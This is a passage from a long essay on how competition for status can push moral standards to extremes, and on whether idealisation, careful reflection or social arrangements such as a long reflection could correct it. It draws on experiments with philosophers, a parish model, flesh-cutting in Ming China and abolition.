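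Much of Byrnes's account is speculative. It requires groups of neurons that sort other people into friends and enemies, and as far as he knows, nobody has found them. One reader objected that he stretches the idea too far when he uses it to explain why someone saves for a car. But his example of the reader and the walker is plausible without any of the neuroscience, and that is enough to raise the problem for idealisation.

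Byrnes's account also suggests what people might lose along with the desire for status. He guesses that about 99 per cent of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, and he doubts that institutions could survive without such people. Laws need people to enforce them, so someone has to trust the police, judges and vote counters. Byrnes thinks that most officials stay honest largely because they take pride in it. He compares people who lack Approval Reward to sociopaths, who may follow a rule while it suits them and look for ways round it.

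The comparison may exaggerate the danger. Byrnes describes a separate Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's happiness and suffering matter to a person directly, so an idealised self could lose the wish for approval and keep sympathy. It might then sit up all night with a sick stranger but see nothing wrong with cheating on its taxes, if it could not picture anyone suffering as a result. An adviser also needs the wish for approval less than a citizen does. Smith's calm squash player can give the real player good advice without sharing his temper, and an adviser without pride could tell real people to keep theirs. Losing the wish for approval would matter more under CEV, where idealised people are supposed to have grown up together and would need some reason to treat one another decently.

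Someone might try to remove only the wish to rank above others and keep the wish for approval. A parish could approve of all its members equally, just as Appiah thinks a country can respect all its workers. But Byrnes thinks both wishes come from the same source. If that is right, it may be hard to weaken one without the other.

Another possibility is to change whose approval the idealised self wants. One reader of Byrnes's second post had tried something like this by replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character. The reader had been unhealthily selfless, but afterwards began to feel proud of acts that benefited them personally, and was hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. The reader called the result a mess, though not a failure. This is a single anonymous report, but it suggests that the choice of audience could matter a great deal.

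Another reader recalled Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. Smith thought that people learn to judge themselves as an impartial spectator would. An idealised self that wanted only to deserve praise would not need an audience or have any reason to outdo others, but it would keep much of what Byrnes values in Approval Reward. This seems the most attractive way to change the desire without removing it, though it leaves open what deserves praise. A parishioner whose elders taught her that a good person visits for eleven hours will imagine an impartial spectator with the same standard.

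### Rank and inherited standards

The desire for rank is easier to deal with when many people's values are combined. If a hundred parishioners each want to be the most admired, each person's wish has one supporter and 99 opponents, so an AI looking for wishes that agree would find none here. Standing also cancels out in the parish model. Each person's gain in standing is s(x − average x), and these gains add up to zero because some people's excess over the average equals other people's shortfall. An AI that chose everyone's hours to maximise their total pay-off could therefore ignore standing and have each person visit for v hours, the number she sincerely thinks right.

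But with λ at 0.9, the standard v rises from the founders' two hours to 7.9 after ten generations, and people visit for 8.9. The AI would remove the extra hour, which comes from the present competition, but leave the 5.9-hour rise in the standard. All the parishioners share this standard, so it does not cancel out, and under CEV their agreement would count in its favour.

Removing the desire for status from each parishioner gives the same 7.9 hours. If the anchor still worked, the standard might then fall over time, reaching about four hours after ten more generations without competition. Without an anchor, it would stay where it was, even though nobody still had the motive that raised it.

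Even the desire for rank cancels out only in some cases. Suppose ninety people enjoy looking down on the other ten. If the AI adds up gains and losses, the ten may lose as much as the ninety gain, but if it counts votes, the ninety win. People can also gain rank without taking it from one another by joining different groups. For example, a poor chess player may do well in a choir. And some people at the top would lose more than they gained from any fair combination of values. A dictator might prefer ruling a poor country to living comfortably as an ordinary citizen of a rich one, though longer life and better medicine might change his mind.

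Yudkowsky included a safeguard that could help with inherited standards. He wanted it to be easier for people's idealised selves to block a decision than to bring one about, and he thought an AI should need especially strong agreement before doing something that people could not yet understand. A minority who thought eleven hours excessive might therefore prevent the AI from requiring that many. But the safeguard would not help if everyone grew up with the standard. It could also protect an escalated demand that is a prohibition. If a fifth of people thought it shameful for widows to remarry, they might be able to stop the AI from helping a widow remarry.

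### An admirer of flesh-cutting reflects

A woman in Ming China might sincerely admire gegu, the practice of feeding one's own flesh to a sick parent. She might believe that a broth made from her flesh can cure her mother, that children owe their parents almost everything, and that accepting pain for a parent shows how much a child cares. She might also want her neighbours to think well of her, without knowing that competition for status has affected any of these attitudes.

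The first step of idealisation is to give her better information. She learns that the broth cures nothing and that people who cut themselves sometimes die of infection. If she admired gegu only as medicine, she will now want a good doctor instead, without anyone having to examine her motives. A comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* applies similar reasoning to Catholicism. The commenter thinks Catholicism is false and that a Catholic could keep the faith only by avoiding certain true thoughts, and so expects a Catholic's values to change on reflection. Many Catholics would dispute the example, but it seems right that a value that depends on a false belief is likely to change when the belief goes.

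But the woman may also admire the cutting for its own sake. In that case, learning that the broth does nothing could increase her admiration, since a daughter who cuts her arm without hope of a cure seems to act from love alone. The woman may also keep her belief about what children owe their parents, because no medical discovery shows how much they owe.

Next she reads what the officials of 1394 wrote about people who wanted honours, and learns how the practice spread. If she is like Betty, she will be ashamed and give up her ideal. She might instead conclude that some people did the right thing for bad reasons, and that those who truly loved their parents deserve all the more credit. Both responses are consistent with everything she now knows.

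Making her values coherent does not settle the question either. Her admiration for gegu conflicts with the rule against self-injury in the *Classic of Filial Piety*. She could remove the conflict by ceasing to admire gegu, or by deciding that the rule is for ordinary times and that a dying mother matters more. Her choice may depend on whether she thinks first about the rule or about the Buddhist story of the endlessly grateful child.

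She could also ask her mother. Many mothers would be horrified to learn what was in the bowl, and a daughter who vividly imagined that reaction might never want to cut her arm. But a mother who had done the same as a girl might be proud.

Finally, suppose someone removes the woman's desire for status. She no longer cares whether the neighbours find out, and she would refuse an honorific tablet. If she still thinks a devoted daughter would cut her arm, she will now want to do it in secret. She might regard this as moral progress, because her devotion is now free of vanity.

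Idealisation would probably still help many people like her, because belief in the cure seems to have been important and the practice was painful. It helps least with someone who has come to value the sacrifice itself. If the competition taught that person to value it, they can go through every step of idealisation honestly and still value it.

### Kosoy's account of real values

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, would expect the woman to change much more. She was the reader who told Dai that people's real values are largely innate. On this view, the woman really wants ordinary things, such as her mother's recovery, safety and a good name. She professes an ideal of flesh-cutting because her society rewards people who do, and she may also deceive herself into believing in it. Her idealised self would not need the pretence, so the ideal would disappear.

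Kosoy proposes to identify people's real values by finding the values that make them seem most like rational agents. This makes her view more specific than the claim that people have hidden depths. A woman who praises gegu in company but quietly sends for the doctor when her own mother falls ill seems more rational if she wants a good reputation and a healthy mother than if she values the sacrifice. The test is less clear for a woman who cuts her arm and tells nobody. She might be acting on a sincere ideal or a mistaken belief about medicine, or performing for an imagined audience.

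Dai was not convinced. He accepted that people might naturally care somewhat about others' happiness, but pointed out that this concern had often been too weak to prevent atrocities committed in the name of morality. He also expected people who settle their values by careful reflection to end up with different values from people who take theirs from a status game. Kosoy thought the two groups differed mainly in their strategies.

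Research on norms gives Kosoy limited support. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms that let people learn the rules around them, follow them, and punish those who break them. These mechanisms could be innate even though the rules are learned. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that people genetically inherit specialised mechanisms of this kind, and argues that culture explains the evidence better. On either account, people learn many of their rules from others, but Kosoy needs to show that a learned rule never becomes something a person values for its own sake. That seems doubtful, since people keep to dietary rules while eating alone and feel disgusted when they break them by accident.

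Even if Kosoy is right, her idealised self would probably still want status, because a desire for status is a good candidate for an innate value. When Dai asked Kosoy what she would want in her own utopia, she described a world with plenty of interesting events, some of them bad, but no true death. She would have a leading part in it, and would rank near the top in whatever people cannot all have equally, including status. These were only her own wishes, before the bargaining with other people that she thinks should settle what everyone gets. On her view, then, idealised people would be free of the standards that past competition had raised, but would still have a motive to start competing again.

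### Asking to be made more moral

The idealised selves that philosophers describe want to find out whether they are wrong. Dai doubts that most people want this, and later quoted Carlsmith's description of his ghost as an example of the rarer attitude. One reader hoped that people with an obedient and very intelligent AI would gradually improve their values, since they would remain free to change their minds. But the reader could not rule out Dai's case, in which people ask to be made more moral and partly mean that they want fewer doubts.

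A request like this fits the wording of CEV uncomfortably well. A zealous parishioner may sincerely wish she were someone who never wonders whether eleven hours is too many. If idealisation makes her more the person she wishes she were, it may first remove the doubts that would have led her to reconsider. Carlsmith raises a similar case of someone who would choose to deceive himself and stop inquiring. An idealisation procedure that gives him full information anyway overrides his own view of how he should reflect, but without that information he may never discover his mistake.

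Having fewer doubts can make a person almost unresponsive to later evidence. Suppose the parishioner is 80 per cent sure of the eleven-hour standard, then hears evidence that is ten times as likely if the standard is wrong as if it is right. Her confidence should fall to about 29 per cent. If an AI had first raised it to 99.9 per cent without giving her any new reason, the same evidence would leave her about 99 per cent sure. She would still be visiting for eleven hours, even though she had listened carefully and reasoned correctly from where she started.

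One of Carlsmith's readers argued that people with firm values have something to lose by deferring to a method of reflection they do not understand. Someone who is certain that cruelty is wrong has good reason to refuse a procedure that might change her mind. People with few settled values have less to lose, so they should find idealisation more attractive. But people can also become very sure of a value by competing over it, which would make them unwilling to reflect on the values that most need it.

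Dai thinks that solving such problems would require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy does and how it should proceed. The breakthrough would have to show the right way to reflect on values, convincingly enough for everyone to accept it. The parishioner might listen to such an argument at 80 per cent, but at 99.9 per cent she would be more likely to ask her AI to help refute it.

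## Whether careful reflection can tell moral insight from escalation

Someone who reflects carefully might notice when competition for status has distorted her values. But reflective people also want admiration, often from one another. Members of a seminar can admire subtle distinctions as strongly as members of a parish admire long hours spent sitting with the sick.

Dai admitted that LessWrong awards status for scepticism and must look absurd from outside. He cited his own repeated accusations that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, and academic philosophers in general were too confident in their reasoning. One reader objected that finding fault earns little status there, because members gain standing from posts rather than comments and it is hard to build a post around someone else's carelessness. Dai answered that several of his early posts had done that, though he agreed that the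 biggest rewards go to new ideas with carefully built arguments.

A competition in scepticism could escalate too. If members of a group admire whoever finds flaws that others miss, they may expect more and more proof, until hardly any moral claim is good enough. Newcomers would learn that standard and think outsiders gullible.

### The dispute over careful philosophy

Dai thinks the firmest result of careful philosophy so far is that nobody knows what people should value or how they should make decisions. He concludes that people should keep their options open for now, and thinks most people ignore this advice because they are busy competing over other things.

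Ngo replied that intellectuals have a poor record. Educated elites have often been the most fervent believers in communism, libertarianism and religion, while many ordinary people who nominally held the same beliefs took them less seriously. He suggested that the world might need less philosophy, and compared it to technology for diverting asteroids, which may carry more risk than benefit. He has more trust in simple rules that have worked well in many circumstances, such as not killing people, even when nobody can fully explain why they work.

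Dai thought that Ngo was confusing careful philosophy with the hand-waving that has usually passed for philosophy. Ngo asked where he could find the careful kind. He did not think most academic philosophy qualified, partly because of who enters each field. Most philosophers of religion, for example, believe in God. LessWrong was an awkward model too. By Dai's own account, Yudkowsky and his institute spent years planning to build the first powerful AI and make it safe. Dai had warned that this would probably backfire, and he thinks it helped inspire the current race between AI companies. He blamed a lack of care and a competing wish to be the hero who saves the world.

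Ngo concluded that "careful thinking" meant little more than whatever Dai credited for his own success. He said his own best work depended on being less careful than others, because he shares half-formed ideas and improves them later. Dai accepted that other things had contributed to his success, but did not know how to give people more of them. He did not object to half-formed ideas, as long as nobody was too confident in them.

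Ngo's criticism is good. If people call philosophy careful only when it turns out well, careful philosophy can never fail, and the advice to trust it does not tell anyone whom to trust. But his alternative has a similar weakness, because a Ming official could have called the honouring of faithful widows a simple rule that had served society for centuries.

To defend his view, Dai needs a sign of careful reflection that people can recognise before they know the outcome. Researchers have tested four obvious candidates: training, familiarity with the question, time to think and a settled opinion.

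### Whether training steadies moral judgement

In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Many people think flipping the switch is acceptable, and most think pushing the man is wrong.

People's judgments about the two versions of the trolley problem depend on which they read first. Those who first read about pushing someone in front of the trolley tend to condemn it, and then condemn flipping the switch too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people.

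The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. It is the usual justification for treating the switch and push versions of the trolley problem differently. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read about the switch first, but only 46 per cent if they had read about the push first. When the experimenters arranged a second pair of cases to shift opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill in such cases is mostly skill in choosing principles to justify judgements that have other causes.

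Working from judgements about cases to a principle is half of what people do when they seek reflective equilibrium, and one of Schwitzgebel's readers pointed out that it is a respectable method. Schwitzgebel answered that it becomes suspect when the judgements depend on something the philosophers would call irrelevant. Two people could each bring their own principles and judgements into perfect agreement and still disagree with each other because they read the same two paragraphs in different orders.

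Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would keep the order of the cases from influencing philosophers' judgments. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long to answer the trolley questions, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 for the first case, but the order influenced them just as much. It also made no difference whether philosophers called themselves experts on the trolley problem or said they had settled their opinion beforehand.

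The wording of a choice mattered even more. Participants chose between a safe policy and a risky one in a disaster. When the experimenters described the results as deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers and 83 per cent of the other participants preferred the risky policy. The figures were 32 and 43 per cent when the same results were described as lives saved.

However, the larger experiment did not reproduce the earlier one's most damaging result. The order of the trolley cases made no detectable difference to whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. Of those who read the switch case first, 59 per cent accepted it, compared with 62 per cent of those who read the other case first. The claim that philosophers choose principles to fit accidental judgements therefore has mixed support.

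Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing in a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, and again found that moral philosophers were not immune. The philosophers seemed to resist one effect that influenced laypeople, in a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, but that advantage would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects. Horvath and Wiegmann also doubt that anyone could predict, without an experiment, where philosophers will do better.

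These findings count against trusting someone's moral judgement merely because she has training and has thought for a minute or two. They bear less directly on competition for status, since the order in which someone reads cases doesn't affect how much others admire her. A philosopher who knows about status-seeking might guard against it better than against the effects of order, or she might do worse because she has something to gain. Researchers could test this by showing philosophers invented opinions attributed to colleagues they admire, much as Willer showed students invented opinions attributed to other tasters. Dai also has in mind reflection that lasts for years and includes criticism from other people, which is hard to reproduce in a questionnaire.

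### What ethicists say and do

If years of moral reflection gave people insight, one might hope to see it in their conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 professors of ethics with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. These figures come from an earlier manuscript of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011):

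| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Thought it good to give a tenth of one's income to charity | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
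| Emails answered, out of three from invented students | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The ethicists had stricter opinions about meat and charity, but they did not clearly behave better on any of the eight issues in the survey. They differed from other professors much more in their opinions about eating meat than in whether they ate it. We would expect this if ethicists compete in what they say, since saying that eating meat is wrong takes less effort than giving it up.

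Schwitzgebel and Rust describe another possibility, that reflection helps people discover moral truths without making them act accordingly. An ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong may have noticed something true about animals but still want a steak enough to order one. The survey cannot distinguish this from competition to hold strict opinions. Ethicists' opinions were related to what they ate, though. Of those who thought eating meat was bad, 27 per cent had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52 per cent of the rest.

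Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether moral argument changes what people do. They divided 1,332 students at a Californian university between discussions of eating meat and discussions of giving to charity. Each student read an article arguing for a demanding conclusion and discussed it in class for fifty minutes. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who discussed meat to buy less of it afterwards. Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, expected no detectable difference.

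Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the discussion, 52 per cent of each group's larger purchases contained meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. The Scientific American report *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* describes the effect as lasting for weeks. In the questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

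Another part of the experiment found no difference between the groups. The researchers gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes, and in each group about 10 per cent of those who used them chose a meal without meat or fish. Few students used the vouchers, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They had also not registered their analysis of the receipts in advance, because they did not know what the data would look like. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a follow-up with 730 students, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, and again concluded that students bought less meat.

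It is not clear that the argument itself persuaded the students. Vegetarians led every discussion of meat, and some told the students that they didn't eat meat. The share of students who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent under one teacher to 59 per cent under another. Some students may have wanted to be like a teacher they admired. But the students did not simply adopt whatever view they read. Those who had read that it is wrong to buy luxuries instead of giving to charity were less inclined than the other group to say they would avoid luxuries. They may have resented the challenge, or understood better how much they would have to give up.

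The class shows that moral teaching can change students' behavior within days, even when they do not know that anyone will check. This is a reason to think reflection can do more than supply excuses. But the students may have either gained an insight or picked up a fashion from their teachers, and they would have to examine the value itself to tell which.

### Removing the reward and the audience

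One way to test a value is to see whether people keep it when it no longer brings them status. Some students in Willer's study rated a dissenter harshly in public but not in private, so their harshness failed this test. Flesh-cutting is harder to judge, because people went on doing it after the Ming court stopped honouring it, but their neighbours still admired them for it.

Even if every reward could be removed, the test would fail to detect most of an old escalation. In the parish model, people who stopped caring about status would give up only the last hour and sincerely keep the rest. An observer who waited only a year would conclude that they had hardly been competing.

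The test can also count against a good value. If a library stopped putting donors' names on its walls, rich families might give less and children would have fewer books. The drop in giving would be evidence about the donors' motives, not about whether children ought to have books.

Another test is whether people act on a value when nobody is watching. The idea is at least as old as the Gospel of Matthew, which tells people to give alms in secret. Schwitzgebel and Rust ran a small version by emailing professors as invented students. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student's email and received all three messages, only 31 per cent answered all three. Most professors thought it wrong to ignore students, and they were surely right, but their failure to reply shows how weakly they held that value.

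People can also pass this test for the wrong reason. A woman who cuts her arm behind a locked door may be imagining how her ancestors would admire her. If Byrnes is right about how often people picture one another's reactions, hardly anyone ever acts without imagining an audience. Some good acts also have to be public, such as petitioning Parliament against the slave trade, though the campaigners' households could also give up slave-grown sugar, where fewer people would notice.

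Both tests therefore help people find out whether they mean what they say. They are useful in Ngo's kind of case, where members of a group privately doubt its demands. But in Dai's kind of case people are sincere, so a value that came from competition will pass both tests.

### Agreement between groups that admire different things

If one group admires people for devotion to their parents and another admires them for success in trade, competition for admiration is likely to change the two groups' values in different ways. A moral belief that both groups reach independently is then less likely to be a product of the competition in either group. Schwitzgebel's proposal to survey many cultures over centuries relies on similar reasoning.

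Independent agreement about morality is hard to find. Muslims and Mongols in China also practised flesh-cutting, but they lived among people who admired it. Most philosophers who write about factory farming agree that the typical North American should eat less meat from it, according to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, but those philosophers read the same books and seek the approval of much the same colleagues. The longer history of concern for animals gives it better support, since Jains and Buddhists in India taught people not to harm animals many centuries before modern philosophers did. But religious communities that admire self-denial give people a reason to compete in it, so even distant groups may reward the same kind of sacrifice.

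Independent groups can also share a mistake. Slavery existed in ancient Greece and in the Americas before Columbus, and many societies with little contact gave men authority over women. Selfishness and superior force were enough to produce that agreement. Someone in 1700 who trusted such agreement would have concluded that slavery was acceptable.

### Comparing eras

In *What You Can't Say*, Paul Graham (2004) makes more practical use of other times and places, comparing them with our own to find the moral fashions of the day. Another of the several methods he suggests is to ask yourself which opinions you would hesitate to express among your peers. If there are none, he thinks you probably believe whatever you are told, because nobody would arrive independently at every acceptable view. He compares such a person's beliefs to a copied map that reproduces the small errors mapmakers add to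 catch copying.

You can also look for ideas that many societies have considered harmless but your own forbids. Graham treats such bans as possible mistakes. In the early 1990s, Harvard gave its staff a brochure that called it inappropriate to compliment a colleague's clothes. He suspects that more cultures would consider such a compliment especially polite than improper. Similarly, a parishioner who believes in eleven hours could learn that people almost everywhere else have thought two hours kind.

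Graham thinks ambitious people adopt a moral fashion first, to distinguish themselves, and a much larger group follows because they are afraid to stand out. This may partly reconcile Dai and Ngo. Ambition could start an escalation and fear could spread it, so each may be describing a different stage.

Graham is wise to ask only whether a forbidden idea might be true, because his method can give the wrong answer. An Englishman who used it in 1787 would have noticed that most societies had accepted slavery, and might have listed opposition to it as a fashion of his own time. Since every real improvement was once new, novelty is a reason to look more closely at a moral demand but not enough reason to reject it.

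Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that this kind of comparison works only if morals vary within limits. Suppose each era's strictness differs from some original level by a typical distance of 3 units, independently of every other era. The average of 25 eras will then typically be 0.6 units from the original level, and the average of 100 eras only 0.3. But if morals follow a random walk with steps of 1 unit per era, studying more history makes the answer worse, because the average of 25 eras will typically be about 3 units away and the average of 100 eras about 6.

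Comparing cultures can still help if they drift independently. If 25 cultures have each drifted a typical distance of 10 units from a common starting point, their average will typically be only 2 units from it. Averaging doesn't work if the cultures copy one another or if something like growing wealth pushes them all the same way, as Hanson thinks may be happening. Even a perfect average would only recover the starting point, which may not be where the cultures ought to be.

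### The people affected

Anyone can test a moral demand by asking whether the people it affects are better off and whether they agree to it. The parish, for example, can ask its patients. This test is closely related to Buchanan and Powell's idea of a surplus constraint, because a rule that burdens people and helps nobody is a good candidate for one.

Benefit and agreement do not always go together. Some older Chinese women whose feet had been bound were proud of them, because they had grown up among people who admired small feet. A patient may insist that she loves long visits because she would be ashamed to send a devoted neighbour home. A child who needs an injection benefits from it without agreeing to it. It is safer to ask people after they have seen an alternative, as Chinese families could once they knew women with unbound feet, and to ask patients when their visitors cannot hear.

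To apply this test, people must also decide whom to count. Abolition benefited the enslaved and cost their owners money, and hardly anyone now thinks the owners' objections should have stopped it. Closing factory farms would reduce animals' suffering, but animals cannot agree to anything, and many of them would never be born. Some people think never existing does an animal no harm, and others think a decent life on a farm is a benefit. Someone who believes animals do not matter morally will say the test concerns only farmers and diners. The test cannot show that she is wrong, because people have to decide who counts before they can apply it.

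### A stopping point and the reversal test

People who want more of a virtue should be able to say how much would be enough, because otherwise competition can raise the demand indefinitely. Abolitionists could say that they wanted nobody to be a slave. Admirers of flesh-cutting could not name a limit, since according to one scripture no amount of flesh would repay a mother's love.

Bad causes can have clear stopping points, though. A ruler who wants to expel a religious minority will be satisfied when the last family has left. Some good aims, such as curing disease, have none. Peter Singer's argument about charity is a difficult case. It implies a stopping point far beyond what most people in rich countries now give. A demand can be extreme because people have competed over it, or because a great many children are dying of causes that money could prevent.

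The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something whether it would also be bad to reduce it. A person who says yes should give a reason to believe that the present level is about the best one. Their main example was human intelligence, which many people oppose raising by artificial means but few would want to lower.

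Suppose a parishioner thinks that ten hours of visiting hospital patients would be lazy and twelve excessive. She may have a good reason, such as that patients are lonely with less company and tired with more. If she can say only that eleven is what decent people do, she is probably defending the standard because she grew up with it. An outside event could help her find out, such as a winter when flu closed the ward to long visits and everyone managed with two hours. In spring, she could ask herself whether she would choose to go back to eleven.

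The reversal test is much less useful for the person driving the escalation, because it is meant to detect status quo bias and she does not prefer things as they are. The retired teacher who thinks eleven hours is too few would gladly say that twelve is better and ten is worse. Asking her where she would stop works better, so the two tests are more useful together.

### The tests applied to three cases

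| Test | Flesh-cutting | Abolition of slavery | Concern for farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people keep the value without the reward? | Disputed: it outlasted official honours, but neighbours still admired it | Probably: opposing slavery now wins little admiration, and people still oppose it | Disputed: in many places it still wins admiration |
| Do they act on it without an audience? | Disputed: one woman barely spoke of it, another wanted fame | In part: some households gave up slave-grown sugar | In part: students bought less meat without knowing that anyone would check |
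| Did groups with different ideas of status reach it independently? | No good evidence | Disputed: enslaved people resisted in many societies, but later abolitions often followed foreign pressure | Disputed: it appeared in India and Europe, but groups in both admired self-denial |
| Do those affected benefit and agree? | No benefit to the parent, though some daughters were proud | Yes for the enslaved; their owners objected | Disputed: animals would suffer less but cannot agree |
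| Can supporters say when to stop? | No | Yes | Disputed: they could close every factory farm, but could not end all animal suffering |
| Does it pass the reversal test? | No: custom alone explains why a daughter should cut this much and no more | Yes: fewer slaves is better all the way down to none | Disputed: people who want neither better nor worse treatment must defend the present level |
| Have most eras and cultures accepted it? | No | Not before the nineteenth century | No |

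Abolition does best on the questions about the people affected, the stopping point and reversal, and flesh-cutting does badly on all three. Abolition does badly on the comparison of eras, at least from the viewpoint of someone in 1787. The evidence about the sincerity of flesh-cutting is mixed. Questions about what a practice does therefore separate these two cases better than questions about motives.

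This supports the tests less than it seems to, because everybody already knows which of the two cases was the improvement. Someone filling in the table with that knowledge would tend to resolve doubtful entries in favour of abolition. Concern for animals is a fairer trial, though most of its entries are disputed. The table can still suggest what evidence to look for. If people who move from a city that admires vegetarians to one that mocks them usually go back to meat, that would suggest admiration had sustained their diet, but it would not show that the animals were treated well.

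Counting the tests a value passes can also mislead, because the tests may overlap. Suppose that a real insight has a 70 per cent chance of passing any one test and a product of escalation has a 40 per cent chance. Someone who initially thinks the two equally likely should be 64 per cent confident that a value is an insight after it passes one test, and about 90 per cent confident after it passes four independent tests. But if the four tests always give the same result, the last three add no evidence and her confidence should stay at 64 per cent. The tests of reward and audience overlap a great deal, since a person who sincerely holds a value is likely to pass both.

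### The moral assumptions behind the tests

A Ming official might have chosen different tests, such as whether a practice honours parents, whether the ancients would have approved, and whether people keep to it when it hurts. Flesh-cutting would do rather well by these standards, and a widow's remarriage would do badly. He might also have said that anyone who asks whether the daughter benefits has misunderstood duty.

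He would have a point, because several of the tests in the table favour particular moral views. Asking whether those affected benefit and agree assumes that welfare and consent matter. Asking for a stopping point favours demands that people can finish meeting over a morality of endless devotion. Looking for agreement between distant groups assumes that moral truth is open to all of them, and someone who believes that God revealed it to one people has no reason to expect that. The tests of reward and audience rely on fewer assumptions about what is right, but for that reason they can do little to show whether a sincere value is a good one.

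Tests that rest on moral assumptions can still settle a dispute between people who share them. The official who admired flesh-cutting also wanted sick parents to recover, and he could have found out that the broth did not help. A farmer and a vegetarian may disagree about whether it is wrong to kill a pig but agree that it is wrong to torment one, and they can visit the farm together to see whether the pigs are tormented. If people share no assumptions that bear on the question, these tests will leave each of them with the view they started with.

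People can also compete to pass the tests. Christians admired those who followed the advice to give alms in secret, and one of their best-loved saints, Nicholas, is famous for throwing gold through a poor man's window at night. A parish that learned to distrust public devotion might begin to admire people who visit the sick in secret, though they would earn that admiration only if someone found out. Visitors would find it much harder to fake a patient's recovery than to learn to look indifferent to praise.

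## Proposals for protecting shared reflection

A parishioner can test the eleven-hour standard on her own, but her answer will change little if everyone around her goes on competing. Several writers have therefore proposed arrangements for a whole society, or for the AI systems it builds, that would keep competition for status from deciding what people end up valuing. Few have had a real trial, so the case for each rests mainly on argument. A remedy can also do damage by causing lock-in, which means fixing a set of values so that they become impossible or very hard to correct later.

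### Waiting before deciding

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted an idea they call the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a stable period debating what a good life is and what kind of society would let people flourish most. It would put off irreversible decisions until the debate had made progress.

A long period of reflection would give moral fashions time to pass. A movement that dominates public opinion for thirty years can do less lasting harm if nobody may make decisions that fix the distant future during those years. But some people might die waiting for cures that a faster society would have found. Hanson objected in 2021 that many small choices add up, within decades, to changes that are very hard to reverse, so preventing them would require strong central control. Whoever held that power might be slow to end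 the reflection.

Dai worries that a moral movement could cut the wait short. He has in mind something like China's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, when students gained standing by denouncing teachers, officials and sometimes their own parents. One of his readers replied that such upheavals are temporary, and that longer trends, such as the end of slavery, reassert themselves afterwards. Dai thought this would be little comfort during a long reflection, because humanity would already know how to build an AI far more capable than people and would be choosing not to. A movement convinced of its own virtue would be tempted to build one at once, accept a higher risk of disaster, and use it to make its values permanent. The reader conceded that this was plausible. Dai still thought a long reflection might be worth pushing for, because the more direct routes to a safe AI looked so unpromising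 to him.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, suggests that the reflection might not take long, since AI systems could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. That would leave less time for an upheaval. In the parish model, however, escalation depends on how many times people revise their standard, not on how long each revision takes. A community that used AI to go through a hundred rounds of debate in a month could escalate as far as the parish would in a hundred generations.

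Dai also favours pausing AI development soon. Another writer suggested that a pause might do ten times as much good later, when AI systems could help solve the problems that motivated it. Dai questioned why there should be only one pause, since an early one would set a precedent for others and people could use it to make AI better at philosophy. He fears that without that work, a later pause would begin with systems that can speed up science and manipulate people but cannot reason well about values.

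### Keeping options open

Dai thinks people know so little about what they should value that they should mainly preserve "normative option value", the ability to do the best thing eventually, with as many resources as possible. A society that took this advice would guard against extinction and refuse to commit itself to any detailed moral code. Competition could still push its opinions to extremes, but later generations could reverse the results.

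The value of waiting depends on the quality of the reflection that follows. Suppose a society has two plans for settling the solar system, and the right one is worth 100 units and the other nothing. If it picks one at random now, the expected value is 50. Waiting reduces the value of the right plan by a tenth. If reflection is then certain to find that plan, waiting is worth 90, and if reflection is right 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 54. But if people end up backing whichever plan their group admires, and this is no better than chance, waiting is worth 45, which is less than choosing now.

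Ngo replied that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, Dai's policy is much the same as what liberals have long recommended. They oppose expansionist powers, which prevents any one regime from dominating the world. Within a country, democracy keeps rulers from entrenching themselves, free speech keeps doctrines from becoming entrenched, and economic growth gives later generations more to choose from. Ngo did not think this was a coincidence, because in his view some rules are so reliably good that people can arrive at them from many different starting points.

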